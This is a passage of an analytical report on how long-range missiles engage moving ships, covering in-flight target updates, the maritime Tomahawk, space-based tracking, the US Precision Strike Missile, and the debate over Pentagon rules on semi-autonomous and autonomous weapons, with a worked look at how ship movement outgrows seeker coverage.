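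The path in the 2015 test ran through a centre on land, which gave controllers a clear place to intervene and an enemy something to cut off. Defense Industry Daily wrote that an enemy may jam the Tomahawk's future links, or detect the transmissions and realise that a missile is coming. One remedy under discussion was a link that works only within line of sight, so that a nearby unit could control the missile. The Navy would then have to let more junior commanders make decisions that fleet headquarters had made before, and the publication wondered whether it would be comfortable with that.

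Relay aircraft and mesh networks, in which each radio passes messages on for the others, can also carry an update when the direct path fails. The 2015 test did not address how well any of these links would survive an attack.

### The maritime Tomahawk

The Navy went beyond synthetic guidance by adding a seeker for ships to its Maritime Strike Tomahawk, also called Block Va. The link can bring the missile to roughly the right place, and the seeker then guides it for the last seconds. According to Army Recognition, the missile can follow mid-course guidance from other units' sensors or use its own seeker, and then makes its final approach within a defined area of uncertainty.

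Overt Defense's *US Navy to Deploy Anti-Ship Tomahawk Missile on Destroyers* (2025) reported that Admiral Daryl Caudle, then head of the Navy's Fleet Forces Command, called the anti-ship Tomahawk a "game-changer" against a larger Chinese fleet. The Navy planned to put it on destroyers by the end of September 2025 and on submarines in early 2026, once testing was complete.

Surface ships did receive it on an early basis in that quarter, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Authorizes Buy of 837 Anti-Ship Tomahawk Missile Seekers*. The Navy now plans to declare it operational in the usual sense in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, and to decide on full-rate production by fiscal 2029. DOT&E had recorded an earlier target of 2025.

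The testing record explains some of the caution. According to DOT&E, the maritime Tomahawk had no operational tests in fiscal 2024. Naval News reports that the later authorisation to buy seekers also covers further development of a passive sensor and work to correct deficiencies that testers had found.

The missile may since have been used in combat, but the evidence is indirect. Sauer and Fabey based their judgement on a photograph of a dark-coloured Tomahawk leaving the destroyer USS *Spruance*, the missile's likeness to pictures in Navy briefings, and President Trump's claim that American forces had sunk nine Iranian warships. None of this establishes that a maritime Tomahawk hit a moving ship, or whether it relied on updates or on its seeker.

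The Navy's spending suggests that it wants both seekers and in-flight updates. Naval News reports an authorisation for 837 seekers up to fiscal 2028. *Navy asks RTX Raytheon to upgrade navigation, communications, and jam hardening* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, January 2026) reports a $380.8 million order to modernise existing Tomahawks, including their communications and their resistance to electronic warfare. Army Recognition reports that the general Block V upgrade, which keeps the ability to receive in-flight target updates, may eventually cover up to 3,992 missiles. Many of those will attack only land targets, for which an anti-ship seeker would be no help.

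### Tracking ships from orbit

An update is only as good as the tracking data behind it, and the aircraft that followed the ship in 2015 might not survive near a hostile fleet. The US Space Force hopes to move much of this tracking to satellites, whose radars would pick out moving objects from the background, a technique called moving target indication. The Air Force used the technique over land with the E-8C, a large radar aircraft it has since retired.

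Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon had worked on such satellites for years with the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs American spy satellites, and that the new satellites could resist enemy threats better than aircraft. Tanks and ships are also easier to track from space than aircraft are, because they move much more slowly. Officials mostly talk about ground targets, but Defense Daily reported that the satellites were to serve Indo-Pacific Command first, and ships are an obvious target in that region.

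According to early reports in August 2025, the first satellites for tracking surface targets would launch within a year. After the Space Force corrected its information, *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission* (Albon, 2025) gave the launch date as 2028. The service had requested $1 billion for the satellites in its fiscal 2026 budget and was already experimenting with simpler radars and cameras in orbit.

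By September 2026, Northrop Grumman was building the system, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Pins Hopes on Space-Based Radar Systems*, and the Space Force had set up its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space, as Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches* reported. A separate constellation for tracking aircraft reached orbit first. In 2025 its technology had seemed less mature and several years away, but Defense Daily's *SB-AMTI Gets $6 Billion Less in Senate Bill Than Envisioned by DAF* reported that its first launches took place in September 2026.

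Earlier plans give some reason for doubt. Defense Daily called tracking moving targets from space a "reconnaissance dream for decades" and pointed to Discoverer II, an unsuccessful effort from the late 1990s. Air Force leaders now say they have the problem much better in hand, but they have not explained why.

Satellite coverage will matter as much as radar quality. During the Kosovo campaign and the 1998 strikes on Iraq, opponents who knew when satellites would pass moved their equipment several hundred metres before the expected attack, according to the National Academies' *Weapons*, a survey for a Navy study from around 2000. A ship's captain who could predict a gap in coverage could change course during it. A constellation with few gaps would leave little chance to do this, but the Space Force has declined to say how many satellites the first batch will contain.

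Satellites could also weaken the human role that makes updates attractive. Lieutenant General DeAnna Burt, the Space Force's operations chief, said at a virtual Mitchell Institute event in August 2025 that success would require "machine-to-machine" command and control, according to Albon. Automation shortens the delay because fewer people handle the data. Officials who favour long-range kill chains, in which sensors and launchers across the armed forces share target data, mainly want forces to be able to fire at what they cannot see. Keeping a person able to change the aim during the flight is an additional requirement that somebody would have to build in.

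### Making the missile faster

One advantage of speed over updates is that an enemy cannot jam it. The National Academies survey argued that the Navy's ability to hit fleeting targets depended mainly on how quickly it could find them and give orders. If the Navy improved those steps, the missile's flight time would become the limit.

The survey described an extreme version of the idea. A drone would watch an area, spot a target and alert a ship, which would fire a weapon at more than eleven times the speed of sound. The weapon would cover 300 miles in two and a half minutes. The concept was for land targets that show themselves only briefly, but a ship at 30 knots would move just 2.3 km during the weapon's flight. The survey assumed that command decisions would take no time, and it acknowledged that the technology needed significant advances.

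The Army's Precision Strike Missile is a more practical example. Soldiers fire it from a truck and first used the original version in combat against Iran in 2026. The Army wants the next version, Increment 2, to hit moving ships as well as targets on land. Fletcher, in Military Times, describes its purpose as sea denial, which means keeping enemy ships out of an area without necessarily controlling it.

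Increment 2 first flew in March 2026. Lockheed Martin's *PrSM Increment 2 Takes Flight and Advances Army’s Moving-Target and Maritime Capability* (2026) said the flight showed an ability to engage moving ships, but the results it reported were more basic: the missile flew 350 km, deployed its protective covers and collected performance data. Taylor (2026) noted in *Precision Strike Missile takes flight with maritime target seeker for U.S. Army* that the programme was still in its technology maturation phase.

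A second test, in August, included engaging a target. In September the Army awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $1.2 billion for production and further development, according to Naval Today's *Lockheed Martin lands up to $1.2b for missile targeting moving ships* (2026). More flight tests are due in 2027, so the Army has committed to producing the first missiles before testing is finished.

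At the speed given earlier for the original missile, a 350 km flight takes about three and a half minutes. A ship at 30 knots can move about 3 km in that time, compared with about 23 km during a Tomahawk's flight over the same distance. The area where the ship may be is more than fifty times smaller, so it contains fewer other vessels that the missile could mistake for the target.

But Increment 2 still carries a seeker, and the Army is developing this version largely to add one. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed completes first flight test for PrSM Inc 2* (2026) gives Increment 2's other name as the Land-Based Anti-Ship Missile seeker. Three kilometres is about twenty times the length of a destroyer, so a missile that dived on the ship's old position would usually miss. Dead reckoning could reduce the error, but not reliably enough if the captain turns. By adding a seeker, the Army is in effect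 accepting that speed alone is not enough to hit a moving ship at this range.

This is a limited concession, since correcting an error of 3 km is much easier for a seeker than searching tens of kilometres of sea, and the seeker is less likely to find the wrong ship. This advantage depends on a fresh sighting, however, because speed does not reduce the data age. The Army therefore needs the aircraft and satellites as much as the Navy does.

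Speed also reduces the main benefit of updates, which is the chance to redirect a missile when controllers learn something new. On a long Tomahawk flight, they have an hour or more to do this. On a flight of three and a half minutes, they would have to notice a mistake, agree on what to do and get a message through almost at once. In practice, the officer who approves the launch of a very fast missile probably makes the last human decision about it.

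## Whether the operator or the seeker selects the target

An officer who approves a missile shot at a ship over the horizon chooses the ship from a report. Later, the missile's software compares the objects its seeker detects with a description of the target, and if one matches, the missile steers into it. Hardly anyone disputes this sequence, but people disagree about which step counts as selecting the target.

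The United States classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the target, and it requires senior officials to review many of those whose targets no operator selects. Groups that want international rules on autonomous weapons also base their definitions on selection, though they use the term differently.

### The American definitions

The American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called the revision "not a major policy change", as Breaking Defense reported. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, agreed that the policy had not changed radically and called the new directive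 an inadequate response to the risks.

The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, was the same except that it used "human operator".

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. On its own, it may acquire, track and identify potential targets, prioritize the selected ones and home in on them at the end of its flight, as long as the operator keeps control over target selection.

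A separate clause covers "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch weapons. They count as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that only operator-selected targets are in the seeker's acquisition basket when the seeker switches on.

The label therefore depends on how people use a missile as well as on how it works. The same missile could meet the test when a crew fires it at a lone ship seen five minutes earlier in open water, and fail it when the crew fires into a busy strait based on an old report. The Department of Defense also requires commanders to get specific approval before using a semi-autonomous weapon in a way that would make it autonomous.

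The clause sets no minimum probability, however. It calls for crews to follow the procedures that give the best odds, which may still be poor if the sighting is three hours old. It also applies at the moment the seeker switches on. A missile that finds nothing at first and keeps searching will bring more sea, and perhaps more ships, within reach of its seeker. The wording does not settle whether the weapon is still semi-autonomous at that stage, which is the one that matters most for onboard reacquisition.

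The Pentagon's definition of a "specific target group" is stricter. It includes a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, but not a general class of targets or a type, such as a particular model of tank or aircraft. An officer can therefore select a flotilla and let the missile hit any ship in it. If the officer instead tells the missile to hit any destroyer of a certain class within an area, nobody has selected a target in the Pentagon's sense, and the weapon is autonomous. The seeker may work the same way in both cases, comparing what it detects with a stored description of that class of ship.

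An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems are exempt, but the department must record why it considers a weapon exempt. The exemption gives programme offices a strong reason to prefer the semi-autonomous label.

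Whatever the label, commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit their intentions, and if it cannot, it must break off or request further input from an operator. A missile that has lost its link cannot request input, so it must break off. A missile that kept searching until it found some ship to hit would therefore breach the policy.

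### The revision that was due in September 2026

These definitions may change soon. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Commentators were still using the 2023 wording in July 2026, and no new text appears to have come out by early October, so the 2023 version seems to be the latest public one.

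The politics behind the order are more about AI companies than missiles. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, an AI company, refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described how, by the summer, a fairly little-known policy document had become central to a debate in Washington over whether the military's limits on AI were adequate.

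The directive's definition of a target group is the part that most needs revision for anti-ship missiles. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, pointed out that the Pentagon had not explained how tightly bounded such a group must be.

### The argument that the operator still selects

Weapons have been finding their own targets at the end of their flight or run since the Second World War. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, begins the American history of these weapons in May 1943 with the Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo that aircraft dropped near German submarines. It used underwater microphones to locate a submarine and home in on it. The Bat, a radar-guided anti-ship glide bomb, followed in 1945.

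Robert Work was deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, while the Navy was developing LRASM. In a paper published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he wrote that American forces decided long ago to let weapons pick and attack targets in the last stage of an attack, especially when the crew cannot see the target. He still considers such weapons semi-autonomous because a person picks the target or group of targets before activating them.

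On this view, finding a target is different from choosing it. The crew that dropped a Fido torpedo had already decided to attack a submarine, and the torpedo's microphones only made up for the crew's inability to see under water. Likewise, an anti-ship missile's seeker makes up for the officer's inability to see over the horizon. The ship moves during the missile's flight, but the officer still wants to hit the same ship.

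The same reasoning applies to groups of targets. Work describes the CBU-105, a bomb the United States used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 small submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each submunition picks its own vehicle. Some critics thought this was inconsistent with Pentagon policy because nobody had chosen the individual vehicles. Work replied that the policy explicitly allows an operator to select a group, and that the weapon may then destroy any target within it. By the same logic, a missile fired at a flotilla may choose which warship to hit and still be semi-autonomous.

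Work proposed seven principles for using such weapons. They come to roughly this:

1. A responsible chain of human command must guide and oversee any use of the weapon, including its rules of engagement.
2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could end in killing, and activating an autonomous weapon is such a decision.
3. People cannot transfer their responsibility for using force to machines.
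4. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must know enough about how it performs, its intended target and its surroundings, including whether civilians are present.
5. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it without further supervision, within the limits that people have set.
6. The standard of human judgment is met as long as the weapon's selection and engagement of a target follow directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.
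7. Commanders must act if a weapon appears to be behaving in unexpected or unlawful ways, and must investigate any unintended attack on civilians or other noncombatants.

The sixth principle settles most of the question in the supporters' favour. Work argues that the weapon's selection of a target is acceptable when it carries out a prior human decision. The fourth principle is harder to meet in attacks over the horizon, because the officer may know little about the other ships near the target. An attack that meets the fifth and sixth principles but not the fourth would still be improper on Work's own terms.

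He also defends this arrangement on practical grounds. If someone had to supervise every submunition from a CBU-105, the attack would need 40 operators, each with a few seconds to decide. Such a rule might push commanders back towards unguided weapons, which could kill more bystanders. People are also not especially reliable at identifying targets. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces to misidentification, mostly by people.

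Manufacturers read the rules in much the same way. BAE Systems, which makes LRASM's sensor, describes autonomous engagement as "fire and forget", a capability that has developed over more than 70 years. It says the Pentagon has long classed these weapons as semi-autonomous or not autonomous because people choose the target or group of targets. But BAE Systems' examples include the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), which was meant to hunt for missile launchers over 62 square miles. Work classes LOCAAS as autonomous, so the company's general assurance doesn't cover all of its examples.

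Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, gives the clearest version of the supporters' view. In his scenario, two F-35 pilots flying to attack a hardened facility largely lose contact with headquarters. They weigh their fuel, the threats and the risk to others, decide to go on, release their missiles and withdraw. The missiles adjust their approach and aim point, while the pilots keep the "go/no-go authority". This is an easy case because a hardened facility doesn't move. Visser also imagines a group of hostile warships that disperses and varies its radio and radar emissions. In that scenario a person checks the target before the strike, but Visser doesn't describe what the missiles do after launch, when the ships could disperse again.

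### The argument that selection has moved

John Markoff brought the opposite view to a wide audience in *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, a New York Times article of November 2014. He opened with LRASM's first test, in which, by his account, the missile cut contact with its operators about halfway and decided by itself which of the three unmanned ships to attack. DARPA's managers gave an account that matches Markoff's on almost everything the missile did, but they described it as identifying the ship it was meant to hit.

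Markoff reported that the Pentagon considered LRASM only semi-autonomous, and that DARPA and Lockheed Martin would not explain how the missile selected a target because the information was classified. Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, told him it was valid to ask whether the missile crossed the line, but did not say that it had.

Mark Gubrud, a physicist and member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, went further, telling Markoff that the missile would operate autonomously when it searched for the enemy fleet. In *Semi-autonomous and on Their Own*, a 2015 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he attacked the label "semi-autonomous". He compared such weapons to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows and take them for real things. The operator has a real ship in mind, but the missile has only sensor signals,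 and its software has to determine that some pattern in them is the target. Gubrud regards that determination as selection. In his view, calling the weapon semi-autonomous because an operator chose a target beforehand hides the step that matters and lets the Pentagon develop hunting weapons without the review it requires for autonomous ones.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, describes autonomous weapons in its 2021 position as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates or launches one, it strikes when information from its surroundings fits a general "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The organisation wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and on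 those designed or used to attack people. For the rest, it wants human supervision and limits on the kinds of target, on how long and how widely the weapon may operate, and on use where civilians are present.

Applied to a missile that has lost its updates, the argument runs:

1. When the officer approves the launch, the ship is out of sight, and the officer has a report of what it was and where.
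2. The missile can't carry the officer's idea of a particular ship. It carries a description and an area to look in.
3. By the time it arrives, several ships may fit the description well enough, or the intended ship may have left and another arrived.
4. The data from its sensors in those last minutes determine which ship it hits.
5. The officer didn't have those data when giving the order and can no longer intervene.

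So the operator approved a description and a place, and the sensor data determined which ship was hit. The operator did not know when the ship would be hit or in what circumstances. Those circumstances matter even if the missile hits the right destroyer, which might by then have surrendered or be picking up survivors beside a civilian vessel.

A Just Security article describes a land-based case that transfers easily to the sea. Aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to take cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. According to the article, doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment. Warships can scatter too. Two ships that leave the same spot in opposite directions at 30 knots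 are about 37 km apart after twenty minutes, perhaps with other traffic between them, so the flotilla an officer selected may no longer exist as a group.

The best evidence for this side comes from Work, one of its opponents. He classes the old Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which searched the area its target could have reached, as an autonomous weapon. He puts it among "bounded search weapons", which hunt for imprecisely located groups or classes of targets within a prescribed area, even though the officer who fired it had a ship in mind, as an officer firing LRASM does. If searching that area made the old missile autonomous, it is hard to see why the same search would leave a newer one semi-autonomous.

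Naval Gazing reports that in a Navy simulation from the 1980s, most of the missiles that hit anything hit a ship that no officer had individually selected. Most of those ships were enemy ships, and a supporter could count some of them as part of a selected group, if the officers had chosen a group.

### How the two sides answer each other

Supporters reply that the critics' argument covers too many weapons. If a weapon selects its target whenever it relies on sensor data gathered after launch, then the Fido torpedo selected its submarines in 1943, and so has every homing torpedo since. "Autonomous" would then describe a large part of every modern arsenal and would no longer distinguish the weapons that people are worried about.

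Critics can accept much of this. The Red Cross definition is deliberately broad, and the organisation considers some mines and existing air-defence systems to fall within it. The organisation asks for limits on most such weapons rather than a ban on all of them. Work notes that the Pentagon excludes mines from its directive. He describes CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that lay in deep water until it detected an enemy submarine and then released a torpedo at it. He judged the risk of an unintended attack extremely low, partly because there were no civilian objects nearby. The same reason largely explains Fido's record. A safe record against submarines is weak evidence that a missile would be safe over a shipping lane, where most vessels are civilian.

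The supporters' appeal to responsibility is also weaker than it looks, because people can be responsible for a result they didn't choose. A captain is responsible when a lookout misidentifies a ship, even though the captain didn't choose the mistake. Work argues, reasonably, that if a step in an attack is uncertain, people must take responsibility for the uncertainty and for the range of results it may produce, but this doesn't show that they chose the result. Critics, in turn, can't conclude that nobody is accountable just because the weapon helped select the target. The officer who fired into crowded water on an old report made a decision that others can judge.

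Supporters' argument from human error doesn't settle whether the operator or the seeker selects the target, because it concerns only how accurately the target is selected. Better recognition software might well hit the intended ship more often than a tired crew would, and that would be an excellent reason to use it.

BAE Systems argues that people cannot make decisions in the few seconds that homing takes. This is true of the final approach, and few critics ask for a person to approve every steering correction. But reacquiring the target may take much longer, especially for a slow drone searching a large area. A person would then have time to look at a picture of the candidate ship, if the weapon could send one. When updates fail, the broken link prevents a person from making the decision, however fast they think.

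Supporters have a stronger reply on policy, because the Pentagon has cancelled a weapon when it thought the search had become too loose. LOCAAS passed its tests, but according to Work, the department's leaders never issued it to the armed forces because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, particularly as the search area or the length of the mission grew. A data link would have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and given an enemy new weaknesses to exploit. The case shows some restraint, but it also supports the critics on one point, since Pentagon leaders themselves treated the size and duration of a search as a reason for concern.

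Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and, according to Just Security, are semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy. Supporters consider this normal, since most military restraint consists of rules that keep weapons from doing all the harm they could. Critics worry that the rules could change overnight without any change to the missile. The lock-on-after-launch clause depends on procedures that outsiders usually can't read, so the Pentagon's classification is hard to verify even if it is correct.

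### Two meanings of "select"

Much of this argument continues because "select" can mean two things. It can mean choosing a particular ship, such as the destroyer a patrol aircraft photographed this morning. It can also mean setting conditions that one ship is expected to meet, such as "a destroyer of this class, within this area, during this half hour". An officer usually chooses a particular ship and then has to turn that choice into conditions, because a missile that has lost contact can only work with conditions.

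When only one ship meets the conditions, the two meanings of "selecting" give the same result. But suppose the missile hits a sister ship steaming 15 km from the intended destroyer. If selecting means naming a ship, the officer selected one ship and the missile hit another. If it means setting conditions, the missile hit a ship the officer had selected.

The American definitions use both meanings of selecting a target. Under them, a type of target is not a target group, so an operator must name something more particular than "any destroyer of this class." The lock-on-after-launch clause, however, relies on conditions, because it depends on what is in the basket when the seeker switches on. Read together, the definitions seem to require procedures that ensure only the named ship fits those conditions.

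The word "identification" adds to the confusion. The 2012 directive defined target selection as the determination that a target is to be engaged. The 2023 version defines it as the identification of a target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement". But it also lists "identifying potential targets" among the tasks that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform by itself, so the difference must lie in the words "for engagement". If a person looks at what the sensor has identified and then decides whether to attack, identification and the decision to attack are separate steps. A missile without a link has no second step, because it attacks whatever it identifies as its target. Gubrud's objection is strongest here, and a revised directive could fix this flaw in the wording.

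The definitions also barely cover near misses of this kind. The Pentagon counts an engagement as unintended if it hits people or things that the commander or operator did not mean American forces to attack. A strike on a freighter would plainly qualify, but a strike on the sister ship might not, since she is an enemy warship that American forces presumably meant to attack at some point. Many officers would regard hitting the sister ship as acceptable and hitting the freighter as a disaster, even though nobody had named either ship as the target.

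The supporters' position is therefore strongest when the conditions are narrow enough to single out the named ship, or at least to exclude everything except enemy warships. It weakens as the sighting gets older and traffic increases. By the same reasoning, critics who object that sensor data determine which ship is hit should worry much less about a short flight over empty water. Neither side's argument requires all searching missiles to be alike, although the labels "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" make it easy to treat them that way.

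Two objections would remain even if the missile always hit the named ship. The first is that the flight is so long that the officer does not know the circumstances at the moment of impact. This applies equally to a missile without a seeker that flies to a building where people may have taken shelter since the launch. The second concerns how the ship was chosen before launch. CSIS argues that the whole kill chain, from first detection to impact, should itself count as a weapon system. If software picks a ship out of satellite images and an officer approves it after a glance, the operator has formally selected a particular ship, and the seeker may find exactly that one. A definition that covers only the missile would leave out the software's role in choosing the ship.

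## How far ships move compared with what a seeker can search

The argument for weapons that search for their targets starts from the claim that a ship's last reported position is out of date by the time the weapon arrives. This is almost always true, but it supports onboard search only when the error in the expected position is larger than the seeker's acquisition basket. The error is easy to estimate, while the size of the basket is much harder to estimate because navies and manufacturers rarely publish it.

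### A formula for the error

Cannon (2004), in *Sensor to Shooter Timeline Equation*, gave a formula for how far a weapon's aim point is likely to be from its target. Cannon was the brigadier general in charge of the US Army's tactical missile programmes, and he had targets on land in mind. His formula is:

total error = √(*L*² + (*V* × *T*)² + *D*²)

*L* is the location error, the distance between the target's reported and true positions. *V* is the velocity error, the error in the estimate of the target's speed and direction. *T* is the time from the sighting to the weapon's arrival, so it includes the data age and the flight time. *D* is the delivery error, the distance by which the weapon misses its aim point. Taking the root of the summed squares allows for errors that partly cancel, and the largest error usually has the most effect on the result.

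In Cannon's example, an observer watches a vehicle on a road and calls for a missile from a launcher 40 km away. The location and delivery errors are 10 metres each, and the velocity error is 1.2 metres per second, roughly walking pace. Commanders take 20 seconds to process the request, the launcher takes another 20 and the missile flies for 240, a total of 280 seconds. The vehicle may therefore be 1.2 × 280 = 336 metres from where the observer expected it. Including the other two errors brings the total to 336.3 metres, compared with 14.1 metres for a stationary vehicle.

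The error grew 24-fold, but Cannon did not conclude that the missile had to search. The missile homed on a laser spot that the observer kept on the vehicle, and Cannon calculated that its seeker could detect the spot across an area more than 900 metres wide. But if his figures are circular probable errors, the usual measure for missiles, half of all shots would be off by more than 336 metres, and some might still miss that area.

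Cannon called time the biggest cause of the error and the only one with much room for improvement, because sensors and navigation were already accurate. He added that the velocity error grows if the target changes speed or direction before the weapon arrives, which matters greatly at sea.

### Movement and uncertainty

The table applies the same reasoning to a ship 900 km away that can steam at 30 knots, assuming that somebody saw it when the missile was launched. The area is a circle around the ship's position at launch.

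| Weapon | Time to fly 900 km | Distance the ship can move | Area in which it may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 12 minutes | 11 km | 390 km² |
| Fast subsonic cruise missile (980 km/h) | 55 minutes | 51 km | 8,100 km² |
| Propeller-driven drone (185 km/h) | nearly 5 hours | 270 km | 230,000 km² |

A Tomahawk flying at about 830 km/h would take 65 minutes, and the ship could move 60 km in that time. The twelve-minute flight time for the ballistic missile is a round figure, close to the twelve and a half minutes in a Chinese magazine's imagined attack on American carriers, which Erickson and Yang summarised in the *Naval War College Review* in 2009.

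These areas exaggerate the problem if the launching side knows the ship's course. If the ship holds that course and observers know its speed to within one knot, or about half a metre per second, then after 55 minutes it has moved 51 km, but the error in its predicted position is only 1.7 km. With a location error of 1 km and a delivery error of 100 metres, Cannon's formula gives a total of about 2 km. An error of five degrees in the ship's heading would matter more, putting the prediction more than 4 km off to one side. Even so, a missile flying to the predicted point would probably have the ship ahead of it when its seeker switched on.

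If the ship turns at launch, it may be anywhere within 51 km of its last known position when the missile arrives. If it reverses course at launch, it will be twice as far, 102 km, from the position predicted by dead reckoning. A later turn causes a smaller error. A ship that turns through a right angle ten minutes before the missile arrives is only about 13 km from the predicted point.

The size of the error therefore depends on what the captain does. A captain who does not know about the launch will not turn because of it, but may turn for other reasons, such as launching aircraft. Chandrashekar, Ganesh and colleagues (2011) noted in *China's Anti-ship Ballistic Missile* that the ships around an American carrier follow one base course and speed, but can all make fast turns once warned of a missile. A planner who relies on dead reckoning is partly counting on that warning coming late or not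 at all.

### The time before launch

These figures all assume that the ship is sighted at the moment of launch. If the sighting is three hours old, the ship may have sailed 90 nautical miles (167 km) before launch. A circle with that radius covers about 25,400 square nautical miles (87,000 square kilometres), slightly more than the area of Austria.

The next table adds this delay to the flight times above and shows how many kilometres a 30-knot ship can travel between the sighting and the weapon's arrival.

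| Weapon | Sighted at launch | 10 minutes before | 1 hour before | 3 hours before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 11 | 20 | 67 | 178 |
| Fast subsonic cruise missile | 51 | 60 | 106 | 218 |
| Propeller-driven drone | 270 | 280 | 326 | 437 |

The area in which the ship may be is about 21 times larger for the cruise missile than for the ballistic missile when the sighting is fresh, but only one and a half times larger when the sighting is three hours old.

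Dmitry Filipoff has used a similar observation to argue that the flight hardly matters. Filipoff manages the online publications of CIMSEC, a professional society for naval affairs, and writes about how a dispersed fleet can combine its missile fire. His argument appears in CIMSEC's *Smart Missile Tactics and Behaviors*, a set of draft notes for that work, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Missiles have become far faster over the past eighty years, while the top speed of warships has not changed.
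2. Between launch and impact, most ships therefore cannot move far enough to make a missile's task much harder.
3. Before launch, people have to decide what to do about a sighting and then get enough missiles ready, and each step can take a long time.
4. Most of the uncertainty about the ship's position therefore builds up before launch, except for weapons with especially long flights, such as the Tomahawk.

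Filipoff is more cautious in his published series on distributed maritime operations (DMO), the US Navy's concept of spreading its forces out while combining their fire. In *Fighting DMO, Pt. 6*, he points out that a report locating a warship can stay useful for a significant time because the ship takes so long to leave the area. In CIMSEC's *Fighting DMO, Part 5* (2023), he writes that the area of uncertainty after launch stays fairly small for the fastest weapons but can reach thousands of square miles for long-range subsonic ones. He doesn't claim in either passage that the delay before launch matters more than the flight. That stronger claim comes from the notes, where he had still marked the arithmetic for checking.

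The claim is right for some shots. In Cannon's formula, a minute of delay before launch adds as much to the ship's possible movement as a minute of flight, so the longer period accounts for most of it. If a cruise missile flies for twenty minutes after an hour-old sighting, the delay accounts for three-quarters of the ship's possible movement. For a ballistic missile, even a fifteen-minute delay adds more than the flight does. Navies have cut these delays since the 1970s, when several hours were typical, but an hour is still longer than most anti-ship missiles spend in the air.

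It is wrong for others, and Filipoff's exception is a large one. A Tomahawk fired to its full range flies for more than two hours, so the delay before launch exceeds the flight time only if the sighting is already older than that at launch. The drone in the table flies for nearly five hours. In Cannon's land example, too, the flight took 240 of the 280 seconds, because the observer was watching the target when the request went out. Filipoff's argument assumes a slow chain of command and weakens as that chain gets faster.

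Some of the delay after a sighting is time people spend checking the target, so shortening it could mean fewer checks. Cannon warned that more human involvement takes more time. He thought software could take over some of the work, such as matching weapons to targets, but that checks on the rules of engagement, harm to bystanders and friendly forces were more likely to need a person.

### What a seeker can cover

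The horizon limits how far a missile flying low over the water can detect a ship. The horizon formula for a ship's radar also applies to a radar seeker, so a seeker 25 metres above the sea can detect a ship 25 metres high at no more than about 41 km, however powerful it is. With that range and a mainly forward view, the seeker cannot cover a circle with a radius of 51 km in one look, though it easily covers an error of 2 km. A missile that flies higher can detect ships farther away, but Filipoff noted that it may lose some of its surprise.

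A seeker that detects a ship's own signals can search a wider area. According to Filipoff, a warship's powerful radars can reveal its location and type up to several hundred miles away. LRASM carries a passive sensor partly for this reason. The area in which the same missile can find a warship may therefore be very wide if the ship's radars are on and much narrower if it isn't transmitting.

The clearest study of how seeker range and target movement interact covers much shorter flights. In *Missile Development Trade Studies to Accomplish Long Range Engagements*, St. John and Hester of Lockheed Martin used a computer model of the Longbow, a radar-guided missile that Army helicopters fire at tanks. They wanted to know what a successor would need to hit targets beyond the range of its own seeker. They added a "spotter", a second platform that reported the target, and ran each combination of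 conditions 100 times with random errors. Launches took place 12, 15 or 18 km from the target, seekers could detect it at 3, 5 or 7 km, and the spotter's report reached the launcher up to 30 seconds late.

Better satellite navigation and better inertial sensors made little difference to the results. Performance depended mainly on the error in the first report, the time that passed, and how far and how quickly the seeker could look. Each extra kilometre of flight gave the errors about five more seconds to grow. A short-range seeker did worse because the missile flew longer before the seeker could detect anything, and because the same error covered a wider angle at the shorter distance.

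Stationary targets caused few problems, though margins were thinner when the spotter was far away and the report was late. Against moving targets, only one of the four candidate seekers could cover the growing error in the worst case. St. John and Hester concluded that a missile without an in-flight update would need a long-range, wide-area seeker to meet the requirement to hit moving targets at very long range.

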